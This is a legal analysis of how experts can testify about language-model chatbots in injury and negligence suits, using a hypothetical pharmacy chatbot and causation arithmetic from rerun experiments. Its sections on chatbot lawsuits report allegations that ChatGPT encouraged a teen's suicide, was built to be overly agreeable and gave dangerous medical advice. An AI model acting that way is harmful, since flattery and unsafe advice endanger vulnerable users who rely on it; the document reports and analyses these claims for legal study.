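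Similarity also matters for evidence about earlier incidents. In the *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Bloom considered whether three previous Autopilot crashes were similar enough for jurors to hear about them. The pharmacy's customer would face the same question when offering other patients' complaints as evidence.

### Language models in copyright cases

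Copyright judges have begun to rely on behaviour testimony, which is evidence of what a language model does. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. Testers used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, and got no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria relied on this result when he rejected the authors' complaint that Llama could reproduce their work, and he ruled for Meta on fair use.

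A Munich court went further in *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025) and inferred what a model contained from its output. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of German songs. The judges reasoned that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the model must have memorised them. They did not need anyone to identify the weights that stored the words. That inference is sound for long passages of verbatim text, which have few other explanations. It is weaker for a short output such as "Double the next dose", which a model could arrive at in many ways.

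Neither court tested an expert's account of a model's internal workings under Rule 702. Chhabria was deciding whether the case needed a trial, and the Munich court was a trial court applying German law.

### Where the chatbot injury suits stand

Expert testimony about causation would face a harder test in lawsuits claiming that a chatbot caused someone's death. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. Judges assume at that stage that the alleged facts are true, so she did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. In January 2026 the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, before the court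 had ruled on any expert evidence of causation.

The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide and helped him plan it. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he misused the product. *Raine* was still pending when *Garcia* settled, and neither case had produced a ruling on causation experts by then. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and by October 2026 there were dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Courts have decided other kinds of claims about ChatGPT's output, including a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which OpenAI won in 2025.

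On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and of misleading consumers about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. They want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The suits are too new for a court to have tested either side's claims or any expert evidence.

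The states are relying on consumer-protection law, which could make the experts' work easier. Such laws usually let an attorney general seek penalties for deceptive statements without proving that they injured a particular person. An expert could compare OpenAI's own test results with what the company told the public, without explaining how the model works internally. The demand for damages might still require proof that ChatGPT harmed particular people. The cases may also settle, as *Garcia* did. They follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

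### Experts who could not explain their own AI tools

Judges have been stricter with witnesses who used AI to produce their evidence. In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a murder case, the defence wanted to show jurors a phone video that a filmmaker had sharpened with AI software. He did not know what videos the software had been trained on, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque. The judge excluded the sharpened version under the Frye test because forensic video specialists did not generally accept the technique.

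In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a damages expert had checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, but he could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot reached its results. The New York judge used three court computers to ask Copilot to value an investment, and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. These answers differ by about 0.3 percent, though the calculation should have one right answer. The judge also had reasons unrelated to AI for rejecting the expert's figures. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence and that a court should examine its reliability before admitting it. The proposed federal Rule 707 would address similar evidence when a party offers it without an expert.

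These rulings don't require experts to be able to explain a language model before testifying about it, though a defendant might cite them for that. The filmmaker and the damages expert asked the court to accept a program's output as accurate. In the pharmacy case, the expert is examining the chatbot's reply, not vouching for it. An engineer can testify that a scale gave three different weights for the same parcel without knowing why, and the judge in *Weber* made much the same observation about Copilot.

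The rulings do apply if the expert uses AI as an instrument. Suppose the expert reruns the pharmacy's chatbot thousands of times and has another language model pick out the dangerous replies. The share it flags will be:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of dangerous replies, s is the share of dangerous replies that the grader catches, and f is the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. If 3 replies in 1,000 are dangerous, and the grader catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the safe ones, it will flag about 13 in 1,000. An expert who reported that figure would overstate the danger more than fourfold, even though the grader is right 99 percent of the time. The expert could correct most of this error by reading every flagged reply and a random sample of the others. An expert who had not done so would be in roughly the same position as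 the witness in *Weber*.

Courts have also excluded evidence from AI specialists. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), a Stanford professor's declaration about the dangers of deepfakes cited nonexistent articles because he had used GPT-4o while drafting it. The federal judge excluded the declaration, although she did not doubt his expertise. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* (2025), an Anthropic data scientist gave evidence about how many of Claude's conversations the parties needed to sample. The judge struck out a paragraph of that evidence because one of Anthropic's lawyers had used Claude to format a citation, and it got the title and authors wrong. Both rulings resulted from a failure to check references, and neither concerned the opacity of language models.

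### Mechanism testimony under Rule 702

Rule 702 requires an expert's testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient data, and come from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Testimony about a model's internal mechanisms has some difficulty meeting each of these requirements.

If the main issue in the pharmacy case were what customers expect of a pharmacy's chatbot, the defence could quote *Benavides* and argue that jurors don't need to hear about components. Testimony about the components would be more useful if the parties disagreed about whether the chatbot's instructions or the customer's wording had produced the advice.

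Experts often can't get the data they need, which include the weights of the exact model and a complete record of its input. An expert who is refused access might instead study a similar model with public weights. The judge could then see the same kind of gap between the data and the opinion as in *Joiner*, where the experts drew on studies of infant mice to explain an electrician's lung cancer.

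The expert can point out that researchers have published the methods and that other people can repeat the experiments. The expert will have more trouble with error rates and controlling standards, because the analyses in Mahale's study disagreed widely.

The greatest danger comes when an expert applies the method to the case. An experiment may show that certain components can produce the advice, and the witness may then tell the jury that they did produce it. A judge could admit the first claim and exclude the second. Experts who name a specific internal defect should also expect a challenge to it. In another Tesla case, the appeals court now considering *Benavides* upheld the exclusion of an opinion about the thickness of battery cell walls in March 2025, as Mealey's reported in *11th Circuit* (2025). Cummings took the safer course by describing the failure the car had recorded and declining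 to say which system was responsible.

General teaching about how language models work avoids most of these problems.

### Behaviour testimony under Rule 702

Expert testimony about a model's behaviour is strongest on the points that most weaken testimony about its mechanism. Counting how often something happens in repeated trials is one of the most familiar methods in science. The expert can publish the prompts and the rules for classifying replies, state the margin of error and invite the other side to repeat the test. Jurors can use the result without understanding how the model works.

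Evidence from testing a chatbot is weakest where the test differs from the event in dispute. If the developer has retired the model, even a perfectly run test of its successor may have little value as evidence. The prompts can also limit what a test shows. A thousand messages written to provoke bad advice can show that the chatbot is capable of giving it, but not how often ordinary customers receive it. An expert who infers frequency from such a test risks having the testimony excluded.

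An accurate rate can also fail to address the disputed issue. If that issue is whether the pharmacy should have known about the danger, the jury needs to hear what its staff had seen before the injury, which a test conducted for the lawsuit can't show.

### Process testimony under Rule 702

Testimony about how people built and tested a system usually draws on the best data, because emails, test reports and sworn testimony from employees exist whether or not anyone understands the model. Most jurors have never seen a company prepare a chatbot for release, so an expert can help them understand what the documents mean. But the expert may not instruct jurors on the law, and adds nothing by reading aloud documents they could understand themselves.

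An expert's method is often just experience, which Rule 702 allows. Bloom accepted that engineers may base opinions on their knowledge and experience without running tests, if they explain how the experience leads to the conclusion. But an opinion that a pharmacy should have tested its chatbot more would probably fail for the same reasons as Moore's excluded opinion that Tesla should have trained its drivers more. The expert has to name the missing test, explain why a careful company would have run it, and say what it would probably have found. The second step is difficult in a young industry with few settled standards.

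Testimony about how the system behaves can supply the last step. If the expert now runs the missing test on the version the customer used, and the dangerous advice appears within the first hundred questions, the expert's opinion rests on test results as well as experience.

### The comparison with drugs

A claimant's lawyer could object that courts have never required experts to explain the mechanism behind a harm. Courts hear evidence about harm from drugs whose action in the body nobody fully understands, so the lawyer could argue that they should not demand more of evidence about AI.

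The objection is right about the law. After the Supreme Court decided *Daubert* and sent it back to a federal appeals court, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote in 1995 that a claimant can prove causation without knowing precisely how the damage occurred. In his example, if fifty people eat at a restaurant one evening and all fall ill that night, the food was probably to blame, even if nobody can analyse the dishes.

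But the families in *Daubert* lost. Kozinski required evidence that the anti-nausea drug had more than doubled the usual rate of birth defects. If a drug exactly doubles the rate, half of the affected children whose mothers took it would have been affected anyway, so the drug is not more likely than not to have caused any particular child's defect. Claimants who can't explain the mechanism therefore need strong statistics instead.

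The comparison with drugs supports letting experts testify about what an AI system does, but not about how it works internally. A doctor who knows from clinical trials that a drug causes bleeding may say so in court, but the trials don't qualify the doctor to explain how the drug causes it.

Chatbots also differ from drugs in ways that help each side. The tablets in a clinical trial contain the same compound as the ones the patient took, whereas a company can change its chatbot overnight, and the rate of bad advice may depend on how customers word their questions. But an expert with a preserved copy of the pharmacy's chatbot can resend the customer's message with one sentence of the instructions removed and see whether the answer changes, while a doctor can't observe how the same patient would have fared without the drug.

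## Causation: what an expert can show by rerunning the system

Suppose the pharmacy left out of its chatbot's standing instructions a sentence telling it to refer questions about missed doses to a pharmacist. The customer must prove that this omission led to the dangerous reply, that the reply led the customer to take a double dose, and that the double dose caused the injury. Rerunning the chatbot can provide strong evidence about the first of these points but none about the other two.

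### Which expert can address which link

A computer scientist can test the link from the omitted sentence to the reply by putting the sentence back and running the conversation again. The customer can testify about the next link, whether the reply led to the double dose, and a psychologist can explain how people usually respond to confident medical advice. A doctor or toxicologist can address whether the double dose caused the injury. In a lawsuit over a suicide, psychologists and psychiatrists would give most of the testimony on the last two links.

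Courts do not strictly reserve testimony about what caused a particular person's illness for one profession. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) cites a court that let a toxicologist testify that a substance could cause a disease but not that it had caused the claimant's. Another court let an epidemiologist testify to both. Even so, a judge is unlikely to let a computer scientist tell the jury that two tablets damaged the customer's kidneys.

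The first link may involve many decisions by different people. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* lists data selection, design, training, testing and tuning, and in the pharmacy case two companies share these tasks. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* that the main difficulty for tort law is that causation is spread across many people's conduct, and that calling AI "unexplainable" can mislead people assessing whether the law works. Reruns help because an expert can change one decision and leave the rest alone.

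### Bathaee's argument that the law's causation tests fail

Bathaee (2018) makes the best-known case for the opposite view in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, which predates ChatGPT. He starts with the fact that a neural network spreads each decision over thousands of units, none of which handles a distinct part of it. He then considers two groups of legal tests.

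One group of causation tests limits liability to results that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that if even a system's creator can't foresee what it will do, a reasonable person can't either, and the test becomes "an arbitrary cutoff for liability". The other group requires a connection between the wrong and the harm. Bathaee imagines an investment fund whose AI buys shares in a company that has lied about its research. To sue for fraud, the fund must prove that it relied on the lie, but nobody can tell whether the AI gave the lie any weight.

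Bathaee's argument about foreseeability relies on too precise a standard. The usual test for legal cause requires only that harm of the same general type was foreseeable, and wrong advice about doses is one of the first things anybody would worry about with a pharmacy's chatbot. His argument is stronger when an AI agent does something of a kind that nobody had considered.

The argument about connection depends on how opaque the system is. Bathaee distinguishes strong black boxes, which nobody can analyse even by experimenting with their outputs, from weak ones, which an expert can probe to find out roughly which inputs matter. He calls both idealisations, but a language model that an expert can rerun is closer to the weak kind. He accepts that an expert with a snapshot (a saved copy of the system as it was at the time) could change its inputs and observe the effect. He writes that the fund's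 opponent could still object that nobody had shown the information to be decisive in general. But-for causation doesn't require that, because it concerns one decision on one occasion.

Legal scholars still disagree about the broader claim. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, writes that opaque and autonomous AI systems challenge the law's assumption of "linear causation". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, replies to such arguments that the common law's general rules on harm are ready for AI, as they were for earlier technologies.

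### General and specific causation

In lawsuits over drugs and chemicals, courts do not always require a known mechanism, but they do distinguish general causation from specific causation. Green and colleagues define general causation as whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it caused the disease in a particular person.

According to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), much of toxicology looks for the mechanism by which a substance does harm, while epidemiology measures whether disease is more common among people exposed to it. Interpretability research resembles toxicology, and rerunning a chatbot resembles epidemiology. But epidemiologists can't knowingly expose people to a suspected poison, so they mostly have to compare people who differ in other ways too, whereas an expert can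 ask the pharmacy's chatbot about a missed dose a thousand times without putting a patient at risk.

For the chatbot, general causation means that leaving out the sentence makes dangerous advice more common, and specific causation means that the omission produced the reply this customer received. An expert can test general causation directly by rerunning the system, but testing specific causation takes a further step. Green and colleagues warn that applying group results to one person is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", although courts have developed a large body of law that does so.

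### The pharmacy calculation

Suppose the expert has a preserved copy of the chatbot and sends it the customer's message 1,000 times without the safeguard sentence, as on the day of the injury. It gives the dangerous advice 120 times. In another 1,000 runs with the sentence restored, it does so 30 times. The excess share is:

(120 − 30) / 120 = 75 percent

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows that the probability that the omission caused the reply may be higher than the 75 percent an expert would naturally give the jury. It defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both the cause and the outcome occurred. This is the but-for test expressed as a number. Nobody can observe this probability directly, because each conversation takes place either with the safeguard or without it.

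Imagine, though, that someone could see what each of 1,000 conversations would have produced both ways. Two very different sets of conversations fit the expert's results:

| What the conversation would produce | Safeguard never backfires | Safeguard backfires as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice with or without the safeguard | 30 | 0 |
| Dangerous advice only without it | 90 | 120 |
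| Dangerous advice only with it | 0 | 30 |
| Safe advice either way | 880 | 850 |
| Probability of necessity | 90/120 = 75% | 120/120 = 100% |

In both columns, 120 conversations go wrong without the safeguard and 30 go wrong with it, so the reruns can't distinguish them. Tian and Pearl's general result, for a rate p without the safeguard and a lower rate q with it, is:

(p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

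The answer is exactly 75 percent only if the safeguard never turns a safe reply into a dangerous one. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention", because it means the suspected cause never protects anyone. The assumption is plausible for many poisons but less certain for a chatbot, because adding any sentence to the instructions changes the probabilities of the words that follow. The safeguard may therefore make a few replies dangerous that would have been safe without it.

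The lower bound of 75 percent does not need that assumption, but it does need what Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, the absence of confounding. This means that conversations without the safeguard sentence must not be riskier for some other reason. The expert decides which runs include the sentence, so the two sets of runs are comparable with each other, but they must also be comparable with the real conversation. If the pharmacy had removed the sentence only for patients with complicated prescriptions, a test with a simple prescription would not be a fair comparison.

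Chance also affects this estimate. With 1,000 runs of each version, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower bound is about 63 to 83 percent, well above half. On this evidence, the expert can say that the omission was more likely than not necessary for the reply, without knowing anything about the model's circuits.

The pharmacy's lawyer might answer that leaving out the sentence usually does no harm, since 88 percent of replies were safe anyway. That is true, but it concerns the chance that the omission would have turned a safe conversation into a dangerous one, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of sufficiency. Here that chance is between 9 and 12 percent. A cause that seldom produces an outcome can still have been necessary when the outcome did occur.

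### When the safeguard helps less

Now suppose that the chatbot gives the dangerous advice 80 times with the safeguard instead of 30. The lower bound falls to (120 − 80) / 120, or 33 percent. The upper bound stays at 100 percent, because the 80 conversations that go wrong with the safeguard could still be entirely different from the 120 that go wrong without it. The customer has to pass 50 percent, which is inside this range. A million more reruns would measure the two rates more precisely but would not show how far the two groups of conversations overlap.

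Additional data can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose the log does not show whether the chatbot had retrieved the medicine's leaflet, so the expert runs half the tests with the leaflet and half without:

| | Dangerous replies without the safeguard | Dangerous replies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet missing (500 runs of each version) | 110 | 20 |
| Leaflet retrieved (500 runs of each version) | 10 | 60 |
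| Total | 120 | 80 |

The safeguard prevents at least 90 dangerous replies when the leaflet is missing, but increases them when the leaflet is retrieved. The lower bound is therefore 90/120, or 75 percent, instead of 33 percent. According to *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026), splitting the data this way raises the lower bound only if the suspected cause increases the risk in some groups and reduces it in others. If a record shows that the leaflet was missing, the expert can use the first row alone, which gives a lower bound of 82 percent. If the record shows that the leaflet was retrieved, the lower bound is zero.

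Records of how people behaved outside an experiment can help as well. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of a Mr. A, who had taken a drug for his symptoms. In a randomised experiment, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, an excess share of only 12.5 percent. Among equal numbers of patients who had chosen for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sources gives a lower bound of:

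(overall death rate among those who chose − death rate without the drug in the experiment) / share who took the drug and died = (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 100 percent

In this example, terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, so those who took it and died would otherwise have survived. Tian and Pearl say they contrived the numbers, and the result depends on small differences in them. If 15 in 1,000 instead of 14 had died without the drug in the experiment, the lower bound would have been zero. The pharmacy's records could add to the reruns in the same way if some customers had used a version with the safeguard and others had not, but the expert would need very precise rates.

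### Rulings that ask for a doubling of risk

Epidemiologists call the ratio p/q the relative risk. The lower bound equals 1 − 1/(relative risk), so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability above 50 percent when there is no confounding. The safeguard that left 30 dangerous replies gives a relative risk of 4, and the one that left 80 gives 1.5.

The families in the Ninth Circuit's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995) failed to show a relative risk above 2. Most of their experts would testify only that the anti-nausea drug was "capable of causing" limb defects, which addresses general causation. The one expert who said the drug had caused the children's injuries could not explain how he had ruled out other causes. An expert who shows only that the pharmacy's chatbot can give dangerous advice would also fall short, because that addresses only general causation.

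The court went further and wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". As a statement about probability, this is right only under the no-prevention assumption. Tian and Pearl describe the doubling rule as conservative because a lower relative risk is compatible with a probability of causation above 50 percent. But the customer has the burden of proof, and a probability that could be anywhere from 33 to 100 percent doesn't meet it without more evidence.

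Green and colleagues report that some courts require a relative risk above 2, while others accept a lower figure combined with other evidence. The Ninth Circuit allowed for the second approach in a footnote. If smoking raises the risk of a birth defect to 1.5 times the normal level overall, a woman who doesn't drink might show that the relative risk among non-drinkers is above 2. The split by leaflet uses similar reasoning. Green and colleagues wrote for the third edition of the judges' manual. *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) has since revised or replaced all of its chapters.

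The court conceded in another footnote that the rule will produce injustice. If the safeguard never makes a safe reply dangerous and would have cut the dangerous replies from 120 to 80, a third of the customers who received dangerous advice did so because the safeguard was omitted, yet none could win on the reruns alone. If it would instead have cut them to 30, all could establish the first link, including the quarter who would have received the advice anyway. The court thought such unfairness was inevitable when judges must rely on probabilities, and left the choice of rule to the states.

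### What can spoil a rerun

All these calculations assume that the reruns use the same system the customer used. If the supplier has retired that model, the expert can test whether its successor is a good substitute by replaying other conversations from the pharmacy's log. If the old model gave bad advice in 12 of 100 similar conversations and the new one does so in 1, the successor is a poor substitute. Even matching rates would not prove that the safeguard has the same effect on both models.

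The standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, may also be incomplete. The pharmacy knows what its own staff wrote, but the supplier may have added secret instructions. The missing text matters because one sentence's effect can depend on the others. Green and colleagues give a similar example from lung cancer, for which the relative risk is about 10 for smoking, 5 for asbestos and 50 to 60 for both together. If a judge won't order disclosure, the expert could try many plausible versions of the missing text and report whether the lower bound stays above 50 percent in all of them.

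Some chatbots keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. A note that the customer prefers short answers might have led the chatbot to leave a warning out of its reply, and the note would not appear in the transcript. The expert needs the notes as they stood just before the customer's message, because the later complaint may have changed them.

Sampling settings can decide the outcome. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reply depends on a choice between two words, and that the figures of 120 and 30 come from a temperature of 1. The same scores would give these results at other temperatures:

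| Temperature | Dangerous replies per 1,000 without the safeguard | With it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 120 | 30 | 75% |
| 2 | 270 | 150 | 45% |

At a temperature of 2, the evidence no longer guarantees a probability above half. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, neither version would give the dangerous advice, so the test could not reproduce the event.

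Missing logs may leave it uncertain whether the safeguard was absent that day. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) deals with uncertain exposure by multiplying the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure took place, given the known outcome. Suppose the other evidence makes it equally likely that the sentence was missing or present. The dangerous reply is itself a clue, because such replies are four times as common without the sentence:

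P(sentence missing | dangerous reply) = (0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 80 percent

Multiplying this by the lower bound of 75 percent gives 60 percent, still enough for the first link. If the other evidence had put the chance that the sentence was missing at only one in four, the same calculation would give about 43 percent.

### Holding the randomness fixed

Ordinary reruns draw new random numbers each time, as did the replays in the investigations of 2026. A lawyer might ask for something closer to the but-for test, in which the rerun reuses the random numbers from the original conversation and changes only the instructions. Counterfactual token generation attempts this.

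An expert can rerun a chatbot with the same randomness because that randomness usually comes from a program, which calculates apparently random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Tian and Pearl's approach assumes that unknown background facts, such as a patient's genes, are the same in the real and imagined versions of events. They warn that this assumption fails in quantum physics, where randomness is intrinsic. A chatbot with a recorded seed is more like the patient, because the same seed produces the same numbers.

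But the same random numbers can lead to different answers, depending on how a program uses them to choose words. Suppose the reply depends on one word, and the safeguard changes the probabilities like this:

| | "Skip" | "Double" | "Ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| With the safeguard | 40% | 8% | 52% |

One method of choosing a word divides the range from 0 to 1 among the words, in the order of the model's vocabulary, giving each a share equal to its probability. It then draws a single number and picks the word whose share contains it. Without the safeguard, "skip" covers 0 to 0.50, "double" 0.50 to 0.62 and "ask" the rest. The chatbot wrote "double", so the number was between 0.50 and 0.62. With the safeguard, "ask" covers everything above 0.48, so any number in that range would produce "ask". Under this method, the chatbot certainly would not have written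 the dangerous word if the safeguard had been in place.

The Gumbel-max method draws a separate random number g(w) for each word w and picks the word with the highest total:

chosen word = the w that maximises log P(w) + g(w)

The safeguard makes "double" less likely relative to both of the other words. With the random numbers held fixed, it therefore never turns another word into "double", so every conversation that goes wrong with the safeguard would also have gone wrong without it. The safeguard would prevent 40 of the 120 dangerous replies in 1,000 and leave 80, so the probability of necessity is 33 percent. Drawing fresh random numbers for the imagined version gives yet another answer, 92 percent, which is just the chance of a safe word with the safeguard in place.

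All three approaches give the dangerous word 12 percent of the time without the safeguard and 8 percent with it, so data on the chatbot's outputs can't show which is right. An expert could inspect the software to find out which method it used. That would settle what this program would have done, but perhaps not what a court wants to know, because responsibility for an injury should not depend on the order of the vocabulary list. If "double" came first in that list instead of second, the first method would also give 33 percent, although the chatbot would behave exactly as before.

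An expert who reports a single figure from such a replay should therefore name the method used and give the results of the other methods. The choice of method matters most when the relative risk is below 2. If there were 30 dangerous replies instead of 80, every method would give at least 75 percent.

### When either of two causes was enough

But-for causation can fail when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Law students learn this from the example of two fires that merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so both people who started them could escape liability. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where a badly written instruction and the customer's phrasing were each enough to produce the dangerous advice.

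An expert who changes one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause can produce the same result. Suppose the chatbot gives the dangerous advice 120 times in 1,000 when both the bad sentence and the odd phrasing are present, 118 times with only the bad sentence, and 117 times with only the odd phrasing. Removing either one seems to make almost no difference, but removing both reduces the number to 6. Testing all four combinations takes little extra work and shows that the two causes can substitute for each other.

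Whether the bad sentence still counts as a cause is a legal question. Courts commonly make an exception to the but-for test when two wrongful acts were each sufficient to cause the harm, but they have disagreed about cases in which the second cause was innocent, as the customer's phrasing would be. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law that Green and colleagues cite, treats something as a factual cause if it was a necessary link in a chain of events sufficient for the outcome, even if another chain may have led to the same result. On that view, the bad sentence could still count as a cause.

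A case with two missing safeguards can look similar but has a different result. If the pharmacy left out its sentence and the supplier left out a filter, and either one alone would have stopped the reply, both omissions pass the but-for test. Neither company can disprove causation by pointing out that the other could have prevented the harm.

### The customer's decision and the injury

The pharmacy could also argue that the customer chose to take the tablets. The customer might have doubled the dose whatever the chatbot wrote, perhaps after reading the same advice elsewhere. Browsing history and earlier messages may help settle this. A psychologist could also show the dangerous reply to one group of volunteers and a safe reply to another. If 70 in 100 say they would double the dose after reading the dangerous reply and 14 in 100 after reading the safe one, the excess share is 80 percent.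 The same bounds apply, and this evidence is weaker still because the volunteers are answering about a dose they will not take.

The legal question is whether the pharmacy is still responsible when a person's decision comes between the chatbot's reply and the injury. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* describes a man worried about his privacy who throws a baseball at a delivery drone and knocks it onto a child. The drone's operator can plausibly argue that the throw was unforeseeable. The pharmacy would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a customer following its chatbot's advice, though it would have a better argument if the customer had taken ten tablets or ignored a clear warning on the packet. A computer scientist can add little here beyond reporting how often the chatbot's replies included a warning.

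For the last link, a doctor has to "rule in" the double dose as something that can cause this injury and then "rule out" the other likely explanations, in the words of a decision that Green and colleagues quote. They also cite *Westberry v. Gislaved Gummi*, in which a court admitted an expert's opinion without any epidemiological study. The expert had ruled out other known causes and relied partly on what happened when the exposure stopped and started again. Removing and restoring a sentence in a chatbot's instructions follows much the same logic.

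Uncertainty accumulates along the chain. Suppose the reruns put the first link at 75 percent, the psychologist puts the second at 80 percent given the first, and the doctor puts the third at 80 percent given the other two:

0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 48 percent

Each expert can truthfully testify that their own link in the causal chain is more likely than not, even though the probability that the safeguard would have prevented the injury is slightly below half. A computer scientist who has shown that omitting the safeguard probably produced the reply should not tell the jury that the omission probably caused the injury.

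## Reasonable care: what an expert can say about negligence without knowing the mechanism

Even if a missing sentence in the instructions probably caused the chatbot's advice, leaving it out may not have been careless. Breach depends on how people and companies acted. The model's supplier may have been careless in training or testing the model, or in what it told buyers about the model's weaknesses. The pharmacy may have been careless in letting the model answer patients, in writing the model's instructions or in handling earlier complaints. The customer may have been careless in doubling a dose without reading the packet, and in many states that would reduce the compensation.

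An expert has to decide early whose conduct the opinion is about, because the model's supplier, the business using it and the customer knew different things and had different options. The supplier can retrain the model but may not know that a pharmacy uses it for questions about doses. The pharmacy knows what its customers ask but can't change the weights. The customer sees only one reply. An expert who testifies that "the system needed more testing" has not said who should have done that testing.

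### A reasonable company or a reasonable model

Jurors may find it more natural to ask whether the chatbot itself behaved reasonably. The law professor Ryan Abbott proposed a test like this in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). He expected suppliers of autonomous machines to face strict liability, which means paying for harm however careful they were. If a supplier could show that its machine was safer than a reasonable person doing the same job, Abbott would apply negligence instead, and the court would judge what the machine did rather than how people designed it. Once machines became safer than people, he would also hold people to the machines' standard.

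Abbott's test would make the expert's job easy in the pharmacy case. A pharmacist could testify that no competent colleague would tell this patient to double the dose, and nobody would need the test records. But judging the reply and judging the company can lead to opposite results. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 replies and human pharmacists do so five times in 10,000. A company may have taken reasonable care in choosing, testing and monitoring that chatbot and still be liable under Abbott's test for one indefensible reply. Under ordinary negligence law, which Abbott wanted to change, the reply is only evidence of how careful the company was.

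### Custom, published standards and the company's own tests

An expert can compare a company's precautions with those of similar companies. The comparison is useful evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after their tugs, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found the owner at fault, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a device that is already available. Courts defer more to custom when they judge doctors, whose profession largely sets its own standard. Developers of language models have no long-established profession like that, so experts who testify about industry custom should expect questions about which companies they included.

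Published standards give the expert something firmer to cite. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023, and its 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "confabulation", or confidently stated falsehood, among the risks. An expert could report which of the framework's steps the pharmacy took. However, although organisations are meant to measure their risks under the framework, it doesn't specify how low a chatbot's error rate must be for it to discuss medicines safely. Whether a company followed the framework also doesn't prove whether it took reasonable care.

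A company's own tests and warnings are often better evidence, because they show what this defendant knew. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra disclosed that a patient's opinion shifted the model's answers to health questions. If the pharmacy had licensed that model, and the customer had asked "I should double up, right?", the pharmacy could hardly claim it had no warning.

Florida is relying on evidence of this kind in its lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. The suit was filed in June 2026, and its ten counts include common-law negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation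 State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. If the state can produce those warnings, an expert could compare them with what OpenAI did next.

When experts rely on internal tests, a company that tests thoroughly creates evidence against itself, which a company that never tests avoids. Negligence law partly corrects for this by judging defendants on what they should have known as well as what they knew.

### A safer design that was available

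The most persuasive evidence of breach is usually a specific precaution the defendant could have taken. The expert has to show that it was available at the time, would have reduced the danger, and would not have cost too much or ruined the product.

In the pharmacy case, the candidate designs include a sentence referring such questions to a pharmacist, a filter that blocks replies about changing a dose, and a fixed script for missed doses. The expert can test each one on a copy of the chatbot. The tests should include harmless questions, because a filter that stops every dangerous reply but also refuses to tell customers when the shop closes is a poor example of a feasible design.

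A defendant would find it harder to dismiss an alternative that it had already built. If Anthropic were sued, it could not argue that the version of Mythos 5 it trained and then rejected was impractical to build. The claimant's expert would still have to show that this version would have avoided the harm and that its drawbacks were worth accepting.

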